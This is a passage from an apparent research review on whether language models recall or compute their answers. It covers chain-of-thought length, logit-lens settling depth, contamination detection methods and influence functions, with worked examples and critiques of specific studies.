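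Arthur argues that the models had not memorized the items, because they made mistakes, mostly on items that people also found hard. People were right 82.5% of the time on the items that R1 got right, and 47.8% on those it got wrong. The mistakes show that R1 was not recalling the correct answers to those items, but it could still have recalled the answers to the others, since the items come from a public dataset that is several years old.

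Davidson used material that the models are very unlikely to have seen. A group of 1,854 people and six reasoning models judged the same random pairs of posts, drawn from a set of 210,000 invented social media posts, and chose which post in each pair was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. About 22 billion pairs are possible, and none has an official correct answer. Davidson made some choices harder by putting the same slur in both posts, or no slur in either. People took 31% longer over these, and the models wrote 51% to 306% more tokens.

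This is the best evidence that length can follow difficulty when there is nothing to recall. Davidson accepts that the models may have learned to write more about close comparisons in general, but that would be a habit rather than a stored solution. The correlation between people's times and the models' token counts was only 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions, but 0.85 to 0.93 when Davidson averaged over the 28 combinations of offensive terms. De Varda's correlation of 0.97 across seven tasks is also between averages, so it does not show that length is a precise measure for a single problem.

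### When the answer is wrong

People and models differ more clearly in how long their failed attempts are. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data for three tasks, comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On ARC puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' failed attempts were about 26% longer than their successful ones.

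Some people seem to have given up early. Among the failed human attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 changes to the grid, and the slowest quarter had 79. The models tended to keep writing, and their failed attempts contained more expressions such as "wait" and "hmm" than successful ones of the same length. The intuitive judgements showed a similar pattern. In relational reasoning, longer attempts succeeded more often for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately, but each model made only five to eight errors there. Each model answered each problem only once, so Wang was comparing different models on the same problem rather than repeated attempts by one model.

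Correct answers tend to come with shorter chains of thought, and anyone who wants to detect recall from length has to allow for this. A model might write less about a problem whose answer it has stored, but it will also get more of those problems right. A simple comparison of lengths would therefore mix the effect of recall with the effect of correctness.

Long failed attempts also raise the question of whether the extra tokens help. Wang proposes running a model on the same problem many times with randomly chosen token limits and measuring how often it succeeds at each limit. If accuracy stops rising while the chains of thought get longer, the extra text is not helping much.

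### A small model that learned to search mazes

Researchers outside the companies that build large models rarely know what those models were trained on. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a small model from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in its training data. The model had about 380 million weights and was trained on 500,000 mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each maze came with the shortest route and a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had found it.

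A* keeps a list of cells that it has reached but not yet explored from. At each step, it takes the cell n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the number still to go. Here the estimate is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls. The record has an entry for each cell that A* adds to the list and each one that it finishes with. Its length is therefore an exact measure of how much searching A* had to do. The model learned to write such a record first and then the route.

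On 1,000 new mazes of the same type, the model found a valid route 80% of the time. Palod and colleagues then gave it 100 grids with no obstacles at all, and it solved 5 of them. On some of the grids, it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, compared the length of the model's records with the length of the real records. On new mazes of the familiar type, ranking the mazes by either length gave almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The ordinary correlation was only 0.40, perhaps because a few of the model's records were far too long. Across five types of maze together, the rank correlation fell to 0.41 and the ordinary correlation to 0.008. On one unfamiliar type, the relationship disappeared.

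Palod and colleagues conclude that length depends on how close a problem is to the training data, and they attribute the match on familiar mazes to "approximate recall". By the working test used here, however, the model computed those routes rather than recalling them, because it had never seen the test mazes and still solved four-fifths of those that resembled its training set. The procedure it used worked only for certain kinds of maze.

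The failures are also harder to interpret than they look. The model solved none of the 1,000 mazes of the unfamiliar type where length stopped following difficulty, so this is weak evidence about length when a model succeeds. An empty grid is not a fair test of an easy problem either, because it is easy for people but unlike anything in the model's training data.

Another result from Valmeekam and colleagues is stronger evidence against the idea that length measures work on the problem. They trained a second model on the same mazes but attached each search record to the wrong maze. This model solved 83.3% of new mazes of the familiar type, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on the correct records and 10.0% for one trained to write only the route. The additional tokens helped, although the records never described a valid search of the maze in question. This model's training did not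 link the length of a record to the difficulty of the maze it was paired with.

These models differ greatly from DeepSeek-R1. They were trained only on mazes, and the first learned to copy records whose length matched the difficulty by design. A large reasoning model is trained on text about most kinds of problem, then rewarded for correct answers. The maze results therefore can't show how often length fails to match difficulty in large models. But they show that a close match on familiar problems need not extend to unfamiliar ones, and R1 must have been trained on plenty of arithmetic and syllogisms.

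Some evidence, including Davidson's posts, suggests that the match extends further in large models. In *Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) used tasks with a known number of underlying steps. They found that models reasoned longer on problems with more steps, but that the number of possible states in the task made no difference.

### How recall could produce the same pattern

Even if the length of a chain of thought matched problem difficulty perfectly, that would not show that the model had computed its answers. Logan's alphabet arithmetic experiments suggest that people take about as long to recall the answer to a hard problem as to an easy one. But a model that recalls a whole solution has to write it out token by token, and harder problems usually have longer solutions, so length still rises with difficulty.

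Suppose a model has stored solutions to three problems with two, four and eight steps, and each step takes 30 tokens. It would write 60, 120 and 240 tokens whether it recited the solutions or worked them out in the same style, so the token counts would match human response times equally well in both cases.

Item recall should look different, since the model could write the answer at once. But a reasoning model may write a chain of thought even when it has the answer stored, so a long one is compatible with either kind of recall.

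*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) uses response length to test for contamination, but in a way that overlooks solution recall. It divides the standard deviation of response lengths by their mean and treats a result below 0.15 as a sign of retrieval. All its datasets scored well above 0.15, which the paper presents as evidence against contamination. The three recited solutions above would score about 0.53, so the test would not flag them as retrieval.

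How easily randomness disrupts a long answer may be a better sign of recall than the answer's length. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) studied models whose training data contained different numbers of copies of a mathematics test. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of models that had seen at most ten copies, and cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

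At higher temperatures, the heavily contaminated models also did exponentially worse as solutions got longer. We would expect this if one wrong token ruins a recited solution. A model with a 99.5% chance of getting each token right would complete a 100-token solution 61% of the time, but a 1,000-token solution only 0.7% of the time. The scores of less contaminated models fell much more slowly with length. But at low temperatures, length made almost no difference to the heavily contaminated models, so this sign of recitation appears only if researchers add randomness.

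### What a sharper test would need

Researchers would learn more from length if they compared problems a model had seen in training with equally hard problems it had not. To be sure which problems the model had seen, and that the two groups were equally hard, they would have to choose at random which half of the problems to put in the training data. They could then train a second model on the other half, so that each problem was seen by one model but not the other. They should compare only correct answers, because failed attempts run longer. They would also need to average many runs, since Arthur's correlations took 8 to 19 runs to settle, depending on the model.

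To detect solution recall, researchers would have to separate the length of the stored solution from the difficulty of the problem. For example, they could add long-winded solutions to some easy problems and terse solutions to some hard ones to the training data. If the model then wrote more on the easy problems, the length of its chain of thought would reflect the solutions it was trained on. Changing the numbers in those problems would show whether the model had memorized the particular solutions or learned a long-winded method.

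Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with length as the measure. The closest is *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026), which compares accuracy on contaminated and clean questions while removing more of the chain of thought. The gap grew sharply as less of the chain remained, because the models could still answer many contaminated questions without it. With the whole chain, the models' ability to reason hid much of the gap. A model can evidently write a long chain of thought for a question it could have answered immediately, so it may write far more tokens than it needs.

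Planted solutions may also be hard to detect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) examined reasoning models trained on worked solutions to test problems. The models became more confident both on those problems and on similar ones they had not seen, so detection methods that rely on a gap between the two found almost nothing. The paper suggests that the models had learned how to solve that type of problem instead of memorizing particular solutions. If so, their chains of thought should be similar in length on seen and unseen problems, because the model would be computing both answers. But the lengths should also be similar if a model recited the solutions it had seen and worked out the others in the same style.

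## Does the layer at which an answer settles show whether it was recalled?

A token count treats all forward passes alike, but a model might settle on its answer after a few layers in one pass and only at the last layer in another. If recall needs fewer layers than computation, the layer at which an answer settles could serve as a measure of response time within a single pass. Researchers could use this measure even when a model answers without a chain of thought.

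### Reading a guess from each layer

As a model processes a token, it carries a long list of numbers, the hidden state, from layer to layer. Layer ℓ works out an update F and adds it:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + F(h(ℓ))

After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a table of weights called the unembedding matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

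The logit lens applies this last step to the hidden state of an earlier layer. It gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Suppose a ten-layer model reads "6 × 7 =" and its most probable next token is "the" at layer 2, "36" at layer 5 and "42" from layer 7 onwards. The answer settled at layer 7, and Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call that layer the prediction depth.

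The idea that depth reflects effort comes partly from attempts to save computing power. If the answers to easy inputs settle in early layers, a program can skip the later layers for those inputs. Using depth to detect recall also assumes that recalled answers are the easy ones.

### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, compare all the probabilities at each layer with those at the last layer, instead of looking only at the top token. For token t and layer ℓ of a model with L layers, the distance between the two sets of probabilities is their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

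D(t, ℓ) = H((p_L + p_ℓ)/2) − ½H(p_L) − ½H(p_ℓ)

Here H is entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. In bits, D is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. The settling depth is the first layer at which D falls to a threshold g:

c_t = min{ℓ : D(t, ℓ) ≤ g}

A deep-thinking token is one that settles in roughly the last 15% of the model's layers. The layer where it settles, c_t, must be at least ρL rounded up, where L is the number of layers and ρ = 0.85. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a response.

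In the ten-layer model, a deep-thinking token has to settle at layer 9 or 10. Suppose the last layer gives "42" a probability of 1, and the lens gives it 10% at layer 7, 20% at layer 8 and 40% at layer 9. The divergences from the last layer are then 0.76, 0.61 and 0.40. With g = 0.5, the threshold Chen and colleagues use, the token settles at layer 9, where the divergence first falls below 0.5, so it counts as a deep-thinking token. If 4 of the 20 tokens in a response are deep-thinking tokens, the ratio is 0.2.

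This definition of settling is loose. If the last layer gives a token a probability close to 100%, the token counts as settled at an earlier layer that gives it only about 30%, even if another token has 60% there. It still counts as settled if its probability falls in later layers and then recovers.

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three effort settings each, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, and a 70-billion-weight Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The questions came from three mathematics contests and GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test. For each model and test, they sorted the responses into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and compared the groups' accuracy. On average, accuracy had a correlation of 0.687 with the ratio and −0.594 with token count. Each correlation comes from only five points, so large correlations are easy to get.

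The correlation was negative in 2 of the 32 cases, both on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. It was −0.657 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking and −0.192 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort. Contamination is unlikely to explain the GPT-OSS-20B result, because the same weights gave 0.730 at low effort and 0.824 at high effort. The correlation also depends on the distance used. For GPT-OSS-120B on the 2025 examination, replacing the Jensen–Shannon divergence with the related Kullback–Leibler divergence changed the correlation from 0.869 to −0.698.

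Response length is a bigger problem because the ratio divides by it. Chen and colleagues show two responses to one geometry problem. The correct one has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, and the wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, so the wrong response contains about 3,850 deep-thinking tokens and the correct one about 710. GPT-OSS-120B also had a lower ratio at higher effort settings, although it got more answers right. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its work over more tokens at those settings, and they warn against comparing ratios across models or settings.

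They also used the ratio to choose which responses should vote on the final answer. On the 2025 examination, accuracy was 94.7% when they chose by the first 50 tokens and 94.0% when they chose by the whole response. A model has barely started on a contest problem after 50 tokens, so the ratio may reflect how a response begins more than the work that produced the answer.

None of this tests for recall, since a recalled answer can be just as correct as a computed one. In a single response from GPT-OSS-120B, the answer "13" settled in a late layer when the model first wrote it, and in gradually earlier layers when it came up again. By then the model could presumably copy it from its own text. If an answer at the end of a chain of thought settles in an early layer, the model may therefore have computed it a few lines before, so researchers should measure the layer at which an answer settles the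 first time the model writes it.

### Paths through the hidden states

Another way to measure effort is to follow the hidden state at one layer as the model writes. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) treat the successive states as points on a path. They define the path's directness as the distance between its first and last points divided by its length. Directness is 1 for a straight path and close to 0 for a wandering one.

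Longer paths are less direct even if nothing else changes. A random walk of n equal steps ends about √n steps from where it started, so its directness is about 1/√n, or 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000. Models write more on harder problems, which makes their paths look less direct.

On programming problems, Gjølbye and colleagues found a median correlation of −0.73 between difficulty and directness for six reasoning models. After they removed the effect of length, the correlation was +0.41, compared with −0.04 for similar models without reasoning training. The difference between the two kinds of model was smaller in mathematics (+0.05 against −0.11) and almost absent in logic puzzles (+0.26 against +0.24). The researchers did not compare familiar problems with unfamiliar ones. But the change of sign shows that length can badly distort an internal measure, and the correlations for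 the deep-thinking ratio are not corrected for length.

### Capitals with a famous rival

To see whether late settling is a sign of computation, we can look at questions that a model can answer only from memory. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, included such questions in a study of 18 language models, with 124 million to 405 billion weights, and two vision models. For the language models, they used the logit lens to compare the correct answer with a particular wrong one at each layer:

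Δ(ℓ) = log p_ℓ(correct) − log p_ℓ(wrong)

The "time to decision" is the layer from which Δ stays at zero or above until the end. (Their formula takes the last such layer, which would always be the final one, so they must mean the first.) If the model never comes to favour the correct answer, the time to decision is the total number of layers. The "change of mind" measures how far the model retreats from the wrong answer. If m is the lowest value of Δ, then

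change of mind = min{0, Δ(L)} − m

when m is negative, and zero otherwise.

Suppose a six-layer model has to complete "The capital of Illinois is", and Δ compares Springfield with Chicago. If Δ is 0.2, −0.5, −1.5, −0.8, 0.6 and 2.0 at layers 1 to 6, Chicago is about 4.5 times as probable as Springfield at layer 3 (e^1.5 ≈ 4.5), but Springfield leads from layer 5 onward. The time to decision is 5 and the change of mind is 1.5.

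The researchers used 42 countries and US states whose largest city is not the capital, and 20 where the wrong city was not a serious rival, such as Marseille for France. Both measures were generally higher when there was a serious rival. In those cases, OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, favoured the rival in its middle layers and the capital in its later ones. The smallest model, GPT-2, favoured the rival throughout, and the largest, Llama-3.1 405B, favoured the capital throughout. Without a serious rival, all three favoured the capital throughout.

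Some of the difference in average time to decision comes from wrong answers, which count as the maximum. That doesn't explain OLMo-2 13B's pattern, since it ended up favouring the right city. "Springfield" can't be derived from the name "Illinois", so a model that gets it right must have recalled it. **Late settling therefore does not show that a model computed its answer.** It may only mean that another answer was competing with the one it recalled. The same could happen with stored products, where 36 and 48 might compete with the right answer to 6 × 7.

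The change of mind was not a clearer sign of reasoning either. For questions about capitals and animal categories (a whale is a mammal, not a fish), which mostly need stored knowledge, it was higher when there was a rival answer. This was not the case for syllogisms or for sentences in which the model had to infer a person's gender.

Hu and colleagues found that adding these and similar measures to the model's final probabilities often improved predictions of people's accuracy and response times. This makes depth a more plausible counterpart of response time. But people also take longer over facts that are hard to recall, so a long response time doesn't show that an answer was computed either.

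### Recalled text can settle late

Recall may also show up late for reasons other than rival answers. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave models prompts that contradicted facts they had memorized. In every model family, the logit lens clearly separated the memorized answer from the one in the prompt only in the second half of the network. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) found that recalling memorized text depended most on the highest layers, while text that the model had not memorized depended more on the intermediate ones.

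*Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (2022) examined how models predict the last word of idioms. In the early layers, the model's eventual choice ranked lower for memorized idioms than for others, especially in GPT-2. The proposed explanation is that a model can guess a likely next word early from the word just before it, but must process the whole phrase to recognize an idiom. An answer that settles early can therefore be a shallow guess, neither recalled nor computed.

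In tests on idioms, the layers did carry some information about recall. A classifier that used the predicted word's rank and probability at different layers could tell memorized predictions from others with 77% to 85% accuracy. But it used the whole pattern across layers rather than a simple rule that answers which settle early are recalled, and the predictions that weren't memorized were guesses rather than calculations.

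Some models may also settle late on almost everything. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) studied models on three kinds of multi-step task. On all three, by one logit-lens measure, Minimax-M2's predictions came close to their final form only 89% to 94% of the way through the network. If the last layers mainly refine predictions that are already nearly complete, late settling is little help in telling whether a particular answer was recalled.

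### How reliable is the logit lens?

The logit lens relies on every layer representing information in the form that the final step takes as input. The lens works fairly well for GPT-2 but not for every model. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction was often the most recent input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also favoured some tokens far more than the final output did. The difference was 4 to 5 bits in most layers, compared with only 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of two Pythia models of very different sizes.

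Their tuned lens translates each layer's hidden state into the final layer's format before reading it:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A·h + b)

The tuned lens uses a separate matrix A and vector b for each layer, trained so that the lens's output matches the model's final output as closely as possible. For one passage, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while the tuned lens did. An answer can therefore seem to settle late because the logit lens could not decode it at earlier layers.

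A trained lens could find an answer in information that the model does not use. To check this, Belrose and colleagues removed the features that most affected the tuned lens. In one layer of a Pythia model, features whose removal had a larger effect on the lens also tended to have a larger effect on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the logit lens alone provides no such causal evidence. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that information the model uses later may never appear as a top-ranked token.

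Hu and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with the tuned lens on models that already had one, and got similar results. They show this comparison for the predictions of human behaviour, but not for the late switch from the rival answer to the capital. Chen and colleagues used only the plain logit lens to compute the deep-thinking ratio.

Both lenses also read only one token at a time. If a model writes 1,238,979 digit by digit, the depth at which the first token settles applies only to the 1, and the other six digits may settle at quite different depths.

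### Nobody has tested depth against known exposure

To test whether settling depth is a sign of recall, researchers would have to know which answers were in a model's training data. No published study appears to have compared the settling depths of recalled and computed answers to equally hard problems, though several have made similar comparisons.

Belrose and colleagues used 143 saved versions of Pythia 12B to find when in training its answer to each multiple-choice question became fixed. Answers that became fixed later in training also tended to settle in later layers, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66 across 11 tasks. Using the logit lens to measure where answers settled gave correlations from −0.34 to 0.62. But a model may learn an answer late because the fact is rare or because the reasoning is difficult, and they did not establish whether the questions were in the training data.

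Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, knew what was in the training data. They gave models 32 tokens from a training text and checked whether the models reproduced the next 32. They used the logit lens to follow the probabilities of memorized and unmemorized tokens from layer to layer. However, both groups came from the training data, so they compared text the models remembered with text they did not. Continuing an ordinary passage also differs from computing an answer.

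*Reason to Rote* (2025) has the most promising design. It trained models on reasoning problems, including four-digit additions, with wrong answers planted in some of them. The models memorized the planted answers but still solved new problems correctly. A model can produce an arbitrary wrong sum only by recalling it, and a correct sum for new numbers only by computing it, so the experimenter knows which process produced each answer. The study used the logit lens and probes, small classifiers trained on the hidden states, to find where the models computed the correct answers. Researchers could use the same models to test whether planted answers settle earlier than computed ones. They should also plant some correct answers, because a planted wrong answer may have to compete with the correct one, as Springfield does with Chicago.

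## How can one establish that a model had, or had not, seen the answer?

Logan knew what his subjects had seen because he had chosen it. When researchers say that a language model "had seen the answer", they may mean that the problem and its answer were in the training data (exposure), that the model can reproduce them from memory (reproduction), or that it used that memory when it gave the answer in question (recall). Researchers usually have evidence only of exposure or reproduction.

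Seeing a problem in training is weak evidence that a model can reproduce it, because models retain only a small part of their training data word for word. A model may have seen the examination problem whose answer is 385 and retained nothing. Reciting a problem is also weak evidence that a model recalled the answer. It may not have stored the answer, or it may have stored it and still worked it out, as Anderson's students may have done with times they had practised. Negative results are no more conclusive, because a search of the training data can miss a reworded copy, and a model that can't recite a problem may still have stored its answer.

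### Searching the training data

Most companies keep their training data secret, so researchers who want to search it mainly use the Olmo models, whose developers publish theirs. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that compares a model's response, word for word, with everything the model was trained on. For OLMo-2-32B, that is 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) uses a simplified version of this method. This version finds every stretch of the response that occurs verbatim in the training data and drops any that lie inside longer ones. It then multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each remaining stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest products (20 for a 400-token response), since common phrases match many documents by chance.

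This method doesn't work for short answers, because a number like "385" occurs in many documents unrelated to the problem. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced moral judgements by OLMo-2-32B and found 86% of the copied tokens in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decisions. But a decision is much shorter than the reasoning before it, so it would contain few of the copied tokens even if the model had recalled the decision.

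Rewording also makes a source harder to trace. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets of more than 15 it usually ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did. Each new name breaks the match, and the short pieces that remain occur in many documents.

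Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, therefore searched Olmo 3's training data by meaning. They called a training example a "semantic duplicate" of a test problem if learning to solve the example would be enough to solve the problem. A program selected the training examples closest in meaning to each problem, and a language model judged whether they were duplicates. The search covered all the data from later training stages but only 1% of the data from pretraining, the first and largest stage.

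They found duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed. Developers' usual filters look for shared strings of text, and none removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates.

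The MBPP figure depends heavily on the judge. It accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that people had marked as different, so with up to 500 candidates per problem, it could produce about 27 false matches for each one before a stronger model reviewed the accepted pairs. Many true duplicates are also very different from stored answers. For an exercise that asks for a function to flatten a nested list, the duplicate is a different function that does the same job. A model trained on that duplicate may have learned a procedure rather than memorized an answer.

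Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of a test, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, and then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on the problems it had seen and to 87.3% on the others. Recalled answers would have helped only with the problems it had seen, so the model had probably learned how to handle problems of this kind. On MBPP, training on exact copies raised accuracy from 46.4% to 63.0% on the problems it had seen but only to 48.8% on the rest, which looks much more like recall. Knowing that a test was in the training data is therefore not enough to establish what the model learned from it.

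### Cutting a problem short

When the training data is secret, researchers can give the model part of a problem and see whether it supplies the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* with MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 mathematics problems. One prompt read "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B continued "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and correctly answered 7. The model could not have inferred 2²⁴ from the opening words, so it must have learned the question in training.

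Given the first 60% of each problem, the related model Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

The test is less reliable when little of the text is missing. Contest problems often end in stock phrases such as "find m + n". Given 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed 5 of the 30 problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which took place after the model's release, and Llama completed 3. Given 60%, neither model completed any.

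Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of the 30 problems from the 2024 examination and none of 100 from a May 2025 version of another test, LiveMathBench. Researchers more often compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, but the newer problems may be harder. Difficulty affects completion rates much less, since a model doesn't have to solve a problem to recite it.

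But a model's completing a question doesn't show whether it recalled the answer or computed it. After completing the questions, the Qwen models wrote coherent solutions, some with Python code that was not run. Wu and colleagues suspect that the training data contained the problems together with detailed solutions. The models could equally, however, have recalled the questions and then solved them.

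### Rewards that had nothing to do with the answer

In reinforcement learning, a program rewards a model's good answers and adjusts its weights to make them more likely. Wu and colleagues considered two explanations for other researchers' finding that Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random, while Llama models gained little or nothing. The training might have drawn out answers Qwen had memorized, or Qwen might have been good enough at mathematics to benefit from almost any training.

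To decide between them, Wu and colleagues used random numbers to generate arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have seen. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on problems with 5 and 10 steps when trained with correct rewards. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced no reliable improvement.

They trace the difference to a rule in the training method, which discourages updates that move a token's probability more than 20% from its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random pushes up and down roughly cancel out. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limits are 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the upper limit has no effect, while the lower one still pushes the probability back up. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write, including memorized answers.

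This is a good reason to distrust gains on MATH-500, but it doesn't establish that memory caused them. The same rule would also strengthen a calculation that the model was confident about. The arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in more than novelty, since their answers often run to many decimal places and Wu and colleagues had to give partial rewards for close ones. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the chat format, since the model did about as well before training without that format. New problems in the style of MATH-500 would make a fairer comparison.

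### Guessing a hidden option

Researchers can test whether a model has seen a multiple-choice question by hiding one of the wrong options and asking the model to write it. A model can work out a correct option, but usually not the exact wording of a wrong one. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried this on six models with 513 questions from MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge. Told which option was correct, the models reproduced the hidden wrong option verbatim 14.2% of the time on average.

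Reddy M and Karmakar also report signs of memorization for 72.5% of the questions. However, this figure includes every question where a model produced at least half the words of a hidden option or filled in a missing word. A model that guesses well can often do both. Even an exact match can be a guess. If the visible options are 10, 20 and 30, the hidden one may well be 40. To find out how often guessing works, they would have to run the test on questions written after the models were trained.

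DeepSeek-R1 never matched an option exactly but got at least half the words right 76.6% of the time, which the researchers call "distributed memorization". It also answered only 29% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, little better than guessing among four options, so the researchers' program probably misread its output. Without R1, the models matched an option exactly 17.0% of the time on average.

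They estimated that contamination added about 4 percentage points to MMLU scores by multiplying accuracy (0.74) by the share of questions they found on the web together with the answer (0.138) and by a fixed factor of 0.4. This formula assumes that exposure raises scores, which is what they needed to show, so the estimate is not a measurement of the effect.

*Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in three older models with about 7 billion weights. The models reproduced all the answer options exactly for 6.5% to 7.0% of MMLU questions when given the test's name, five examples and the question without its options. On average, they were 47.2% less accurate on those questions than on the others.

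Xu and colleagues counted 909 to 982 questions as memorized, and concluded that models learn some questions by rote without understanding them. But most of those questions may be among the nearly 900 in MMLU about moral scenarios, which small models do badly on. These all share the same four options, such as "Wrong, Not wrong", so a model could copy the options from the examples without having seen the question.

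### Tracing an answer to the documents behind it

Ruis and colleagues came closer to establishing what a model draws on for a particular answer. They used influence functions, which estimate how the answer's probability would change if a document had counted for slightly more in training:

influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, f for the log-probability of the answer and L for the model's error in predicting document x. With the minus sign, ∇L gives the direction in which training on x pushes the weights. H⁻¹ adjusts this push for how sharply it would raise the model's error on the rest of the training data, and ∇f converts the change in the weights into a change in the answer's log-probability. To check the estimates, Ruis and colleagues removed influential documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed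 the same number of documents at random.

The most influential documents rarely contained the answer to a mathematical question (7.4% of the questions for the smaller model, none for the larger), but they did contain procedures. For all 20 questions about the slope of a line, at least one of the 100 documents that most influenced the larger model gave the method in code or as a formula. For the smaller model, this was true of 16 questions.

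The main weakness is that the 5 million documents were only a sample of the training data. If a problem's solution occurred in just a few documents, the sample would probably miss them. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample contained answers to some of the steps, but in documents ranked outside the top 500. Influence can also come from superficial features such as layout, and Ruis and colleagues attribute part of their results to the format of the steps.

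They also left out fine-tuning, the later training on selected examples. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to that stage and found that hard mathematics problems and easy programming problems helped in both fields. A programming exercise is unlikely to contain the answer to a mathematics problem, so the model must have learned something more general from it. That could be a method, or only a habit of exploring more before answering, which the study also found helpful.

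An experimenter can also control what a model sees in training. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes models that were first trained on sequences generated by simple algorithms and then taught other tasks. Different kinds of sequence improved different abilities, which suggests that models can carry over procedures from text that contains none of the answers to the later tasks.

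*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) measures how closely the model's choice of each token follows patterns in the pretraining data, such as what usually came after the preceding words. This gives some evidence about a particular response, but matching a common pattern doesn't prove recall. For example, 42 usually follows "6 × 7 =" in the training data, but a model that worked out the product would write 42 too.

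### Answers that nobody had published

A model cannot have stored the answer to a problem that nobody had solved before. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. By rescaling the grid, Erdős got n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that the exponent must approach 1 as n grows.

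In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many values of n, the model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, and had given it a collection of Erdős's problems. The verdict "false" would prove little by itself, since the model could have guessed it, but the proof cannot have been item recall.

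*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by nine mathematicians including Alon and Bloom, explains that the model did draw on earlier work. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems, called number fields. Specialists already knew how to build the infinite sequences of fields it needed, and one step resembles an argument that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh published in 2007.

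The new idea was to keep moving to more complicated fields (of higher "degree") instead of taking more and more points from one field. Sawin, one of the nine, says people might have missed it because the natural approach gives the same bound with any single field, the one Erdős had found, so nothing suggests that a more complicated field would help. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited degree but didn't find one.

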